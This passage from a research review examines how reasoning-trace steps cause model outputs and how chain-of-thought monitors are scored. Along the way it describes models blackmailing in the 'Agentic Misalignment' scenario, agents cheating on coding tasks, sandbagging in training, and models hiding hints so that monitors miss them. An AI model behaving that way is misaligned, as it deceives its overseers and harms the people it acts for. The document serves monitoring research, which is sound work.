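The fabricated claim seems to act early and the assertion late. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that they had no matching traces without planted text, so the late rise may partly reflect the point at which the model normally commits to an answer. Selection forced both curves to rise, so the contrast between the two groups is more reliable than either curve alone. But the point where a trace passes 50% doesn't show whether it rose gradually or in one jump.

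### How the probability moves in ordinary traces

In traces without planted hints, Du and colleagues found that 1.8% of steps were consequential with thinking mode off and about 0.5% with it on. Thinking traces are much longer, so the counts per trace differ less than the shares do. Qwen3-1.7B averaged about 1.3 consequential steps per response with thinking off and 0.8 with it on, though the thinking results cover fewer sets of problems.

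The researchers also sorted the traces by how the probability of the answer changed. They called an answer likely at a given step if at least 32 of the 50 rollouts reached it. They called a rise in probability sudden if a single step accounted for at least half of it, and gradual otherwise. The table shows the main patterns for responses that ended in a wrong answer.

| Path to the wrong answer | Thinking off (three model sizes) | Thinking on |
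|---|---|---|
| Likely from the first step | 1–3% | 12% |
| Sudden climb | 48–56% | 24% |
| Gradual climb | 39–46% | 59% |

For the thinking model, most wrong answers had no single step that accounted for half of the climb toward that answer. Individual steps could still be consequential, since three jumps of 0.25 would count as a gradual climb. Only 13% of the thinking traces contained a run of small jumps in the same direction, so many of the gradual climbs probably combine several moderate jumps.

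The correct answer was likely from start to finish in 61% of responses with thinking on, compared with 24% with it off. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking helps mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before the response begins. The result doesn't establish this, because every rollout from the first step still includes full reasoning. If a model needed to reason but always reached the correct answer by doing so, its line would be flat at 100%. A flat line shows that the model didn't need that particular trace, but only a test such as forcing an immediate answer can show whether it needed to reason at all.

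The same caution applies to their experiment with 100 moral disputes, where adding a cue cut the share of responses with a consequential step from 58% to 15%, though the responses were nearly as long as before. The share fell both in the 58 disputes where the cue reversed the model's answer and in the 37 where the model's answer already matched the cue. In the other five, the model kept its answer despite the cue, and its traces looked much the same as before.

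The sum of advantages explains the fall, because once a cue raises the starting probability from 0.6 to 0.98, the whole trace can add only 0.02. But the cue stays in the prompt for every rollout, so the results don't show whether it acted through the reasoning. If researchers moved the same trace to a prompt without the cue, the probability might climb from 0.6 to 1. In that case the model didn't need this particular trace to reach the cued answer, but the cue could still have taken effect through the model's reasoning.

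### Required, recoverable and redundant steps

Du and colleagues describe a logical expression in which a required step has zero advantage because a strong model can work it out again. Suppose the expression is "(X and Y) or Z", where X and Y are both true. The table compares resampling the step "X and Y is true" to replacing it with "X and Y is false", assuming the model accepts the mistake.

| | Answers "true" with the step | After resampling | After the mistake | Advantage | p − q |
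|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z is false | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Z is true | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

When Z is false, the answer depends on the step, but the model can recover it. When Z is true, the answer has a second sufficient basis, which philosophers call overdetermination. Advantage is zero in both cases, so a reviewer needs the substitution to tell them apart. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026), which proposes a training method, also scores how strongly later reasoning depends on a step separately from how far the step moves the model towards the correct answer.

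Traces contain a lot of redundancy. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut off correct traces from four reasoning models after each step and forced an answer. On two sets of mathematics problems, the models could do without the last 61 to 93% of steps on average. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough in at least half the traces. But they looked for the shortest opening that produced the right answer, so a lucky early success counts even if the next forced answer is wrong. They also didn't test the models with no steps, which would show whether the first step contributed anything.

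*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on grade-school mathematics. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 55 percentage points, yet deleting one sentence of the reasoning changed the answer only about 4% of the time. Later sentences may repeat the deleted result, so 4% probably understates how much the answer depended on each step.

Their most extreme result, for Kimi-K2.5, is less reliable. Reasoning supposedly raised its accuracy on the same problems by 94 points, although only 1% of deletions mattered. Without reasoning, the model scored 3% on a task with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%. This suggests that the experiment failed to obtain or read its answers, but Basu and Chakraborty tried several prompt formats and concluded that the model can't answer without reasoning.

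### Backup causes

Theories of actual causation are meant to identify what caused a particular event, even when the event would have happened anyway. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw wasn't necessary, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown, but most people still say she broke it.

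Halpern and Judea Pearl's solution is to test necessity while holding some other facts fixed. In Halpern's 2015 version, a set of events caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The events and the outcome all happened.
- Changing the events would have changed the outcome, provided that certain other facts stayed as they actually were.
- No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

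Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. No similar argument works for Billy's throw. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) expresses the general idea this way: a cause is necessary for its effect under some appropriate condition.

The payment agent could have a backup too. Suppose it approves 90% of the time with the sentence about the manager and 85% of the time with a different sentence, because its reasoning then usually includes the point that the amount is below the approval limit. PN is between 0.06 and 0.17. The limit doesn't appear in the recorded trace, so the reviewer can block that thought whenever it appears in a rollout. If approvals then fall to 30% without the sentence and stay at 90% with it, PN is between 0.67 and 0.78 with the thought blocked. The sentence may well have produced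 the approval, even though the agent would probably have approved the payment without it.

### Two sufficient reasons

Overdetermination differs from having a backup in that both routes to the outcome are active, rather than only one. For example, the trace might mention both the manager and the approval limit, with either thought alone nearly enough for approval.

| Thoughts in the trace | Approval rate |
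|---|---|
| Both | 95% |
| Either one alone | 90% |
| Neither | 20% |

Removing one of the two thoughts lowers the rate of the answer by five percentage points, and the probability of necessity (PN) for that thought is at most 0.11. Removing both lowers the rate by 75 points, and PN for the pair is between 0.79 and 0.84.

Halpern's version of this case is a forest fire started by lightning and a dropped match, either of which would have been enough. His 2015 definition treats the two together as the cause and each as only part of it, whereas the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions count each as a cause by itself. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) does the same for several arsonists who each drop a match. Reviewers can avoid this dispute over labels by reporting the effects of removing each thought separately and of removing both.

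Many small contributions to an answer can act like votes. In a 17–2 election, no single vote decides the result, but moving any eight votes from the winner to the loser would reverse it. Under Halpern's definition, any eight of the winner's votes are therefore a cause of the result, and each of the 17 is part of such a cause. Similarly, fifty reasoning steps with an effect of 0.01 each can matter together.

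### The choice of what to hold fixed

These theories don't specify which facts about a trace a reviewer should hold fixed. Blocking every other reason for approval would make almost any remaining reason look necessary. Halpern accepts that he can't prove any definition is the right one, and adds judgements about which comparisons are normal. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main Halpern–Pearl theories conflict with a principle that any account of backup causes and overdetermination should satisfy.

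Holding earlier steps fixed can also mislead. Suppose the agent writes "This invoice might be fake," which lowers approvals from 90% to 50%, and then "No, the supplier is on the approved list," which restores them to 90%. The second sentence has an advantage of 0.4, but only because the first had an advantage of −0.4. In a similar puzzle from Halpern, an assassin adds poison only because a bodyguard has added an antidote. If we hold the poisoning fixed, the antidote was a cause of survival, even though the person would also have survived without it. The agent's two sentences together left the approval rate at 90%, so a reviewer should test them as a pair.

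*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) extends actual causation to random processes. Under its definition, an outcome depends on an event if changing the event might have changed the outcome. This works for a bottle that either breaks or doesn't, but it is too broad for a language model. At ordinary sampling settings, almost any replacement step leaves some chance of a different answer, so nearly every step would count as a cause. Reviewers still need probabilities to separate the steps that mattered from the rest.

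### Testing steps together

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* moved from studying single steps to studying groups of steps because the models could recover the answer after any of four kinds of tampering with one step.

A reviewer can measure the combined effect of neighbouring steps using rollouts they already have. The advantage of a block of steps is the rate after its last step minus the rate before its first. If ten consecutive steps each raise the rate by 0.03, the block raises it by 0.3. Near a rate of 50%, detecting that rise takes about 40 rollouts per side, compared with roughly 4,400 for any one of the steps. But a trace of 144 steps contains 10,440 possible blocks, so a reviewer who picks the one with the largest rise and doesn't measure it again will probably overestimate its advantage because of the winner's curse.

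Scattered steps are harder to test because each combination needs its own rollouts. The same trace has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Testing every pair for an effect of 0.1, with a correction for the number of pairs tested, would take about 1,460 rollouts per side, or about 15 million for the altered versions alone. Halpern proves that checking causes is computationally hard in general, even when every rule connecting the events is known.

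A practical solution is to narrow the search in advance. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) does this by defining one pool of suspected causes and another of facts to hold fixed. Before looking at any counts, a reviewer could sort the sentences into ten groups by content, such as every claim that the manager has signed off. Testing each group and each pair of groups takes 55 comparisons. The groups should be small, because a large enough group will always seem influential. The largest group, the entire trace, has an effect of 1 − V₀ whatever it contains.

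## What can monitoring studies conclude about traces they cannot label one by one?

Developers who monitor reasoning traces want to know how often a trace reveals what influenced the model. Suppose some payment requests include a note saying that the chief executive wants the invoice paid today. If the agent approves a request because of the note, a monitor should be able to detect that from the trace. Nobody can directly count how often it does, because nobody can collect the approvals that the note caused. An approval that needed the note may look just like one that would have happened anyway, and replaying the random draws doesn't reliably separate the two.

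If an agent tampers with a test file, the change is visible in the file, so researchers can check the monitor's verdict on each run. They can't do this for an influence on an answer, which leaves no such record. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, proposed a way to score monitors without individual labels. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the tests and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. OpenAI plans to include the results in the system cards for its future reasoning models, for as long as monitoring traces remains an important part of its safety strategy.

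### The minimum reporting rate

Researchers run each prompt many times with the factor under study and many times without it. Here p is the rate of the target outcome with the factor, and q is the rate without it. Suppose the agent approves 80% of requests with the chief executive's note and 50% of the same requests without it. In 100 runs with the note, 80 end in approval, and at least 30 of those approvals depended on the note. As a share of the approvals, this is the excess fraction:

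(p − q)/p = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

A monitor that detects every approval that needed the note must flag at least 37.5% of all approvals. The excess fraction is therefore a minimum reporting rate, even though nobody knows which approvals make it up. The monitor's score is

score = min(1, share of approvals flagged / excess fraction).

If the monitor flags 16 of the 80 approvals (20%), its score is 0.2/0.375 = 0.53. Whichever 16 it flags, it misses at least 14 approvals that needed the note.

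A low score doesn't show whether the agent or the monitor caused it. Guan and colleagues distinguish traces that leave out the relevant information from traces that contain it in a form the monitor can't interpret. But they don't expect a trace to include everything. If an agent does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4, a monitor that can work this out can still follow the calculation.

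### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose the monitor flags 30 of the 80 approvals. That meets the minimum, so its score is 1. But as many as 50 of the approvals would have happened without the note, and all 30 flagged approvals could be among them. The monitor would then have a perfect score without flagging any approval that the note caused.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, work out how far the flags can be trusted. They define causal recall as the share of outcomes caused by the factor that the monitor flags, where "caused" means that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor. If t is the share of target outcomes flagged, R is the excess fraction and p is greater than q, then

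max(0, 1 − (1 − t)/R) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, t/R).

The upper limit equals the score and holds if as many flags as possible were on approvals that needed the note. The lower limit holds if as many as possible were on the other approvals. The table shows both limits for the payment example.

| Approvals flagged, out of 80 | Lowest possible recall | Highest possible recall (the score) |
|---|---|---|
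| 16 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 77 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 |

The score stops rising at 30 flags, but a monitor that flags 50 or fewer could still miss every relevant approval. It has to flag 77 to guarantee a recall of 90%. A monitor can therefore score 1 and still fail, although a score below 1 does mean it has failed, apart from sampling error.

The limits hold even if the note sometimes prevents an approval. Fu and colleagues also prove that every value between the limits fits the same data, so more runs alone can't determine which value is correct. OpenAI researchers independently derived equivalent limits in October 2026.

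A better choice of test can narrow the range. If the outcome never occurs without the factor, the factor caused every target outcome, so the recall equals the share of those outcomes that were flagged. The range is also narrow if the outcome is rare without the factor. For example, if p is 0.8, q is 0.02 and 60% of the target outcomes are flagged, the recall is between 0.59 and 0.62.

Causal recall leaves out cases in which a model used a factor but didn't need it. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a model follows a correct hint in 80% of runs and, independently, would find the right answer without the hint in 25%. With the hint, it is right in 85 of 100 runs. In 60 of them it needed the hint, in 20 it followed the hint but would have been right anyway, and in 5 it didn't use the hint. If the model reported every use of the hint, it would do so in 80 of the 85 correct runs, or 94%. The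 minimum reporting rate is 71%, because it counts only the 60 runs in which the model needed the hint.

### Runs that should raise no alarm

A monitor that flags every run has perfect recall. To penalise it, researchers need negative examples, which are runs that the factor did not influence.

*Monitoring Monitorability* takes its negatives from two places, as *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains. It counts every run without the factor, and every run with the factor that doesn't end in the target outcome. Researchers calculate the share of runs that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged separately for each condition, so a monitor can't do well by avoiding false alarms only where the factor is absent. The combined score, g-mean², is

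g-mean² = score × √(share unflagged without the factor × share unflagged with the factor but without the target outcome).

Suppose the monitor flags 5 of 100 runs that lacked the chief executive's note, and 2 of the 20 runs in which the agent held the payment despite the note. The earlier score was 0.53, so g-mean² is 0.53 × √(0.95 × 0.90) = 0.49. If the monitor flagged every run, g-mean² would be 0.

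Bürger and colleagues object to both kinds of negative example. Runs without the note are correctly labelled but too easy to classify. An agent is unlikely to repeat a note it never received, so a monitor could pass by checking whether the trace repeats the note.

When the agent holds a payment despite the note, the label may be wrong, because a factor can also push a model towards another outcome. An urgent message from the chief executive is a familiar sign of fraud, and the agent may hold the payment for that reason. A monitor that reports the note's influence would then be right, but g-mean² would count the report as a false alarm. The outcome rates in the example can't show how often this happened, because they are consistent with the note having prevented an approval in all 20 of these runs or in none.

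The approvals with the note don't provide negative labels either. Between 30 and 50 of them would have occurred without the note, but nobody can tell which ones, and the note may have contributed even to those. Bürger and colleagues accept negative labels only in special cases where researchers can rule out an influence on other answers.

G-mean² still has some use despite this objection, because it penalises indiscriminate flagging. But two monitors with the same g-mean² may differ in how many of the flags counted as false alarms are actually correct. Bürger and colleagues report only the uncorrected score and compare their judge's labels with labels made by hand. This comparison guards against a judge that reports influence everywhere, but not against a model that lists every factor as a reason for its answer, which they acknowledge would get a perfect score.

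### When chance looks like an influence

A low score indicates a failure only if the factor changed the outcome. If the factor has no effect, chance can still make the excess fraction positive, and the formula then gives a minimum reporting rate for an influence that doesn't exist. Suppose the true rate is 50% in both conditions, with 30 runs in each, the number Guan and colleagues use. When the estimated effect is positive, it averages about 0.11, which implies a minimum reporting rate of around 20%.

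This problem misled OpenAI's researchers in a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. In the original paper, g-mean² fell late in a model's reinforcement learning, as if the model had begun to hide its sandbagging. Guan and colleagues later concluded that the drop came from how they had selected problems. Late in training, many of the model's wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so the traces for those answers contained no sandbagging.

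OpenAI now uses some of the runs to check that an effect is statistically significant and the others to calculate the score. It doesn't report a score if fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, so with the new check it reports none from about training step 600 onwards.

Smaller samples make the problem worse. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) uses four rollouts per test instance to study models that pass text through the same network layers several times. If a hint has no effect and the model is right half the time, then with four rollouts in each condition the hint would appear to help 36% of the time. In those cases, the minimum reporting rate would be at least 25%.

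Wang and colleagues tested questions with three different numbers of passes and kept only those on which the hint appeared to help at all three. Only about 5% of questions on which the hint had no real effect would get through this filter. When they told one small model to hide the hint, its score on logic questions fell from 77.9% with four passes to 41.8% with eight. Both figures come from the same questions, so the fall is more reliable than either figure alone.

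### How much does the model need its reasoning?

One explanation for unreported influences is that the model settled on an answer at once, without needing to reason, and the trace is a justification written afterwards. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that traces become monitorable when a task requires reasoning, and Bürger and colleagues set out to test this. A task requires reasoning in this sense if the model can't reach the answer without writing some reasoning, even if it doesn't need any particular step.

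They consider it too coarse to divide reasoning into necessary and unnecessary, because a model may need to reason about a task without needing to reason about the factor a monitor is looking for. They propose four levels and illustrate them with an agent that cheats on a coding task. A forward pass is one run of the network, which produces one token.

| Level | What requires reasoning | Example |
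|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task and the cheat are both very simple |
| 1 | The answer | The agent must reason to find that the task is too hard, but can then cheat without planning |
| 2 | The answer and the factor's influence on it | The agent considers cheating implicitly while it works on the task, but no part of its processing is specifically about cheating |
| 3.m | At least m consecutive forward passes mainly about the factor | The agent has to plan a complicated cheat |

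Each level also meets the conditions of the levels before it. Bürger and colleagues expect influences to become visible at level 3.m if m is large enough, but they haven't tested this. Even at that level, a model could do the processing internally while writing about something else.

Other researchers use the same formula as the score in *Monitoring Monitorability*, but they state the assumptions behind it. They think a trace should mention every key influence on an answer. Nobody can observe how often a factor was a key influence, so they use the excess fraction as a lower bound on that frequency.

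This requires two assumptions. The first is that the model reaches the target answer without the factor's influence no more often when the factor is present than when it is absent. The second is that a factor with a systematic influence is a key influence unless its total effect, p − q, is vanishingly small. Bürger and colleagues concede that a factor might raise the rate just by tipping close decisions, which is one reason they ignore effects below 0.08. Someone who rejects the second assumption can still accept that the trace omitted an influence, but may not think the trace should have mentioned it.

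To reach level 1, a case must also pass a test of necessity. The researchers make the model answer without reasoning and keep the case only if the probability of the target answer is below 1%. In the cases they keep, the target answer can't have been fixed before the reasoning began.

### Patient sex and thyroid disease

A suitable test needs questions that are hard to answer without reasoning and have many possible answers, so that lucky guesses are rare. Bürger and colleagues used three classification tasks:

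- **Thyroid disease.** The model chooses among 10 conditions using 22 facts about a patient, such as age, medication and laboratory results.
- **General diagnosis.** The model chooses among 48 conditions using a simulated patient's age, sex and interview answers, from a dataset called DDXPlus.
- **Olympic athletes.** The model guesses which of 14 sports an athlete competed in from eight facts, such as height and country.

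They added multiple-choice questions with hints as a comparison. The target was the hinted option for those questions and the correct answer for the other tasks. They removed a factor by deleting the prompt sentence that contained it. They tested two Qwen3 models and two Gemma 4 models, and their main results are for Qwen3-8B.

A language model judged whether each trace left a factor out, only mentioned it, or used it in the reasoning. A factor counted as reported only if the trace used it, because models often begin by restating all the patient's details. The researchers checked 498 of the judge's labels by hand and agreed with 93 to 95% of them, depending on the task.

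In the thyroid task, a patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses, and whether there was a query about the patient's use of the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never reported either influence, so both scores were close to zero, even when the model needed to reason. In the general diagnosis task, the scores for age and sex were also well below 1. The scores for a family history of anaemia and for the city that hosted the Olympics were below 1 too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

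The 19% and 24% are averages over cases in which the factor's effect passed the threshold of 0.08, so they don't mean that sex influences a fifth of all the model's correct thyroid diagnoses. The researchers sampled 50 to 100 patients per condition, but for one condition, an underactive thyroid with few symptoms, only 13 patients qualified for the analysis of sex and 14 for the analysis of the thyroxine query.

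Deleting a sentence also changes the prompt's wording, which can affect the answer whatever the sentence said. Bürger and colleagues tried to rule out such effects by requiring more than five qualifying patients for each factor and condition. But they kept only patients for whom the factor raised the rate of correct answers. Even if deletions raised or lowered that rate at random, a few patients would qualify. Deleting a medically irrelevant sentence from the same prompts would show how many patients to expect by chance.

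They suggest three explanations for the missing reports. The factor might subtly bias the reasoning, the model might use it implicitly, or the model might reason about it internally without writing this down. Implicit use is plausible for sex, because normal laboratory values can differ between men and women. By the standard that Guan and colleagues apply, a monitor with the same medical knowledge might not need an explicit mention of sex in the trace. The judge looked only for stated use, so the study did not test everything an expert reader could infer from the traces.

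On the hinted questions, Qwen3-8B could choose every hinted option without reasoning, so every trace that left out the hint could have been justifying the answer after the fact. But Qwen3-4B and the smaller Gemma model gave some hinted answers only when they reasoned, and their traces still reported the hint too rarely.

### Does the influence pass through the reasoning?

Even if a model has to reason about a diagnosis, it could bring in the patient's sex at the last moment, when it picks an answer. Its reasoning would then have nothing to report. Bürger and colleagues tested this for the two thyroid factors by measuring the direct effect, the part of a factor's influence that doesn't depend on changing the reasoning:

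1. Take a trace that the model wrote without the factor in the prompt, and force an answer at 20 evenly spaced points.
2. Find the earliest point after which the most likely answer no longer changes.
3. Add the factor to the prompt, but keep the trace up to that point and the network's stored internal values for it as they were.
4. Recompute the probability of the target answer at that point.

The increase in probability is the direct effect. Averaged over 1,000 traces for each qualifying patient, it was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence therefore required a change in the reasoning, which places these failures at level 2 or above.

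When the researchers held only the text of the trace fixed, letting the internal values respond to the new prompt, the figures rose to 8% and 22%. Most of the influence therefore seems to work by changing the words the model writes, even though the factor isn't mentioned in them. The pattern was similar in traces where the model followed a professor's hint without mentioning it.

These experiments require a lot of computation. The whole study took about 3,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors and 2,000 hours on the newer B200, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. Without staged sampling, which reduced the computation needed, the thyroid task alone would have required 23 million traces from each model.

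Some easier measures don't require establishing what influenced any answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models perform without reasoning and how well they can control what they write in their traces. OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. The first proxy can mislead, as in the thyroid results, where Qwen3-8B couldn't reach those diagnoses without reasoning, but what had influenced the diagnoses still didn't appear in its traces.

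### Training models to report an influence

Fu and colleagues tried to make traces more informative by training three open models to describe the role of hints, added evidence and pressure in the prompt. They used three training methods and three monitors, which gave 27 combinations of model, method and monitor. For each combination, they looked at runs where the factor was present but the target outcome didn't occur, and multiplied both limits on causal recall by the share of these runs that the monitor correctly left unflagged.

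The figure based on the upper limit rose in all 27 combinations, and the figure based on the lower limit rose in 26. Mistral Small 3.2 gained the most, going from 45.8 to 76.3 out of 100 on the upper figure and from 36.6 to 61.6 on the lower one. On one set of logic questions, however, training a small Qwen model raised the upper figure by 12 points, while the lower figure fell by 6. A study that reported only the usual score would have recorded an improvement. These estimates come from eight runs per condition and include no margin for sampling error.

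Without negative labels, even the consistent gains are hard to interpret. In the reinforcement learning method, a response earns 4 points if it gives the target outcome and its trace credits the added text, and loses 2 points if it gives the target outcome without crediting the text. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model would have given the same response without the added text, so a model can earn the most by crediting the text every time it produces the target outcome.

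One test asked Qwen3.5-9B to choose the main selling point for an app that was marketed as protecting privacy but secretly collected user data. The added text stated that downloads and a promotion might suffer if the model didn't highlight privacy. In a sample trace from before training, the model rejected using deception to gain downloads, but its final answer promoted privacy. After training by any of the three methods, the model wrote in the sample traces that it was promoting privacy because of the added text. That explanation may be more accurate, but the app's existing marketing could have led the model to the same answer.

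If the payment agent credited the chief executive's note in all 80 approvals and none of the 20 refusals, both figures that Fu and colleagues report would be perfect, even though 30 to 50 of those approvals would have happened without the note.

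## When is it justified to call a monitored trace decisive or not decisive?

A step is decisive if the outcome would have been different without it, so a verdict on the recorded payment depends on what "without it" means. The table gives invented results for three experiments on the sentence about the manager. The agent approves the payment 90% of the time when the sentence is present.

| What takes the sentence's place | q | PN | What the reviewer can say |
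|---|---|---|---|
| A handwritten "Let me think about this carefully" | 0.85 | 0.06 to 0.17 | With a general remark in its place, the agent would probably have approved the payment anyway. |
| A different sentence that the agent sampled | 0.30 | 0.67 to 0.78 | If the agent had written something else at this point, it would probably not have approved the payment. |
| A different sentence, with the thought about the manager blocked until the end | 0.10 | 0.89 to 1 | If the agent had never assumed that the manager had signed off, it would almost certainly not have approved the payment. |

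With 100 rollouts on each side, sampling error widens the three ranges to 0–0.27, 0.55–0.90 and 0.80–1, so each conclusion still holds.

The results don't contradict each other, but reporting only one can make the sentence look trivial or crucial. For an incident review, blocking the thought usually comes closest to what people want to know, because "the agent approved the payment because it assumed the manager had signed off" is a claim about an assumption, not one line of text. Replacing only the sentence shows whether this was a turning point in the trace. The handwritten remark mostly shows whether a generic interruption would have stopped the agent.

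The gap between 0.30 and 0.10 means that, of the 30 approvals in 100 rollouts after a sampled replacement, at least 20 depend on the thought reappearing later. A reviewer should choose the question before running any rollouts, since otherwise they can pick whichever experiment gives the verdict they prefer.

### The legal standard

Courts face a similar problem when they decide whether an exposure made one person ill. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) distinguishes general causation, whether an agent can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it did so in a particular person. In US civil cases, a plaintiff has to show that specific causation is more likely than not, a probability above 50%.

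According to the legal blog Schachtman Law (2011), the court in *Cook v. United States*, a 1982 case about Guillain–Barré syndrome after swine flu vaccination, ruled that evidence of a more than doubled risk meets this burden. The blog also quotes the first edition (1994) of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for US judges, which used the same threshold.

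The relative risk for a reasoning step is p/q, and a ratio above 2 guarantees that the probability of necessity is above 50%. The ratio is 3 when the agent samples a different sentence and 9 when the thought is blocked, so both meet the legal standard.

A court also has to assume that the plaintiff resembles the people in the study. Dey and Mockus (2018), in *A Matching Based Theoretical Framework for Estimating Probability of Causation*, point out that this assumption often fails. The same assumption is much safer for rollouts, because they all start from the same text as the recorded run.

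They also warn that when an outcome is rare, small errors in the data can completely change the result. This applies to rollouts too. Suppose an agent deletes a log file in 2 of 100 rollouts with a step and 1 of 100 without it. The estimated lower limit on PN is 50%. One more deletion without the step would reduce it to 0%, and one fewer would raise it to 100%.

### When the risk less than doubles

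If p is less than 2q, it doesn't follow that the step probably wasn't necessary. Courts have disagreed about similar reasoning. In 2001, a federal court in New York excluded expert testimony on causation and noted that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a relative risk above two, according to Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*. An appeals court had rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis in 1999, in the litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

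Robins and Greenland objected to this inference because an exposure can also contribute to cases that would have occurred anyway, as in their leukaemia example. Schachtman Law's *Contra Parascandola's Reduction of Specific Causation to Risk* discusses a later version of the argument, which adds that diseases often have several interacting causes.

In reply to Greenland, Schachtman Law argues that the burden of proof stays with whoever claims causation, and that if risks differ between groups, researchers can apply the doubling rule within the relevant subgroup. Neither point helps much with a trace. A developer who says a flagged sentence was not decisive is also making a causal claim and should have to support it. Rollouts from one prefix leave no narrower subgroup to study.

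The bounds show when such a claim is justified. PN is certainly above 50% if q is below p/2, and certainly below 50% if q is above 1 − p/2. Between these values, p and q don't determine whether PN is above or below 50%.

| Rate with the step, p | Probably necessary if q is below | Probably not necessary if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
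| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The undecided range has width 1 − p, so it is narrow when the agent nearly always takes the action after the step and covers most possible values of q when the agent rarely does.

Even when q is above the upper threshold, the step may have produced the outcome, with another reason that would have led to the same outcome without it. For the result with the handwritten remark, we can therefore say that the agent would probably have approved the payment anyway, but not that the sentence played no part.

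A 50% threshold suits a lawsuit, which has to end in a decision for one side. An incident reviewer can leave a question open and may want more certainty before calling a step decisive or not decisive. If the reviewer requires 95% certainty either way and p is 0.9, q has to be at most 0.045 or at least 0.955. None of the three results for the payment would meet either limit.

### The trace as a whole

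A reviewer can also ask whether the agent needed its reasoning at all. For a whole trace, p is 1 and PN is 1 − q. Suppose the agent approves the payment in 1 of 100 samples when it has to decide immediately, and in 40 of 100 when it reasons again from the start. It would almost certainly not have approved the payment without any reasoning (PN is 0.99), but the chance that it would not have approved it with a new trace is 60%.

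The model uses only a few tokens when it decides immediately, so this verdict takes less compute to establish than most. If the answer appears in none of 59 immediate attempts, the reviewer can be 95% confident that PN is above 95%.

Studies often use far fewer attempts. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* counted a correct mathematics trace as necessary if the model got at least four of five immediate answers wrong. A problem the model solves half the time without reasoning would pass this test about 19% of the time. The filter is good enough to collect mostly necessary traces, but it doesn't establish that any particular trace was necessary.

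The same study shows that a necessary trace may depend little on its individual steps. The researchers cut each trace to the shortest opening that led to the right answer, then deleted steps one at a time as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text stayed reasonably likely. They could remove 69 to 82% of the steps, depending on the model and problem set, when they used signals from inside the network to choose the order of deletion. Deleting steps in random order worked almost as well, and better in one of the ten combinations of model and problem set. This suggests that many traces contain several sets of steps that would each be enough, so the reasoning can be necessary even if the model could do without any given step.

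On easy questions, the whole trace may be unnecessary. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. At each point in a trace, they predicted the answer either by forcing the model to answer, by reading its internal values, or by having another language model read the text so far.

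On general-knowledge questions, the first two methods were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the reader could identify the answer only later in the trace. If an immediate answer already matches the final one 90% of the time, PN for the whole trace is only 0.10. On difficult science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, which suggests the models were using the reasoning to find the answer. Some of the gap on general-knowledge questions comes from the instructions, which let the reader withhold an answer until the text pointed to one, so that it wouldn't solve the question itself.

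Forcing an answer can also make reasoning look more necessary than it was. In smaller models, forced answers were less accurate relative to the readings of internal values, perhaps because the models wouldn't have written the interrupting text themselves. A reviewer should therefore check that the agent can give a sensible immediate answer to easier requests.

### Did survival statements drive the blackmail?

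Macar and colleagues conclude in their summary that statements about self-preservation do not meaningfully drive blackmail. Later they call this a "null finding" that isn't definitive, because they measured only the text. The statements' importance scores of 0.001 to 0.003 support the claim that they had little effect on average. Whether one of them was decisive in a particular trace depends on how likely blackmail was without it.

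Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which introduced the scenario, gives blackmail rates for five models. The table shows how high PN could be if removing a statement didn't change the rate.

| Model | Blackmail rate | Highest possible PN |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 27% |

For Claude Opus 4, an average effect of zero would be strong evidence that the blackmail in a given trace didn't depend on the statement. For DeepSeek-R1, the statement could still have been necessary in up to about one case in four, even with an average effect of zero. A small effect changes this only slightly. At a blackmail rate of 79%, a score of 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points. If the statement raised the rate from 76% to 79%, the probability that it was necessary (PN) would be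 between 0.04 and 0.30.

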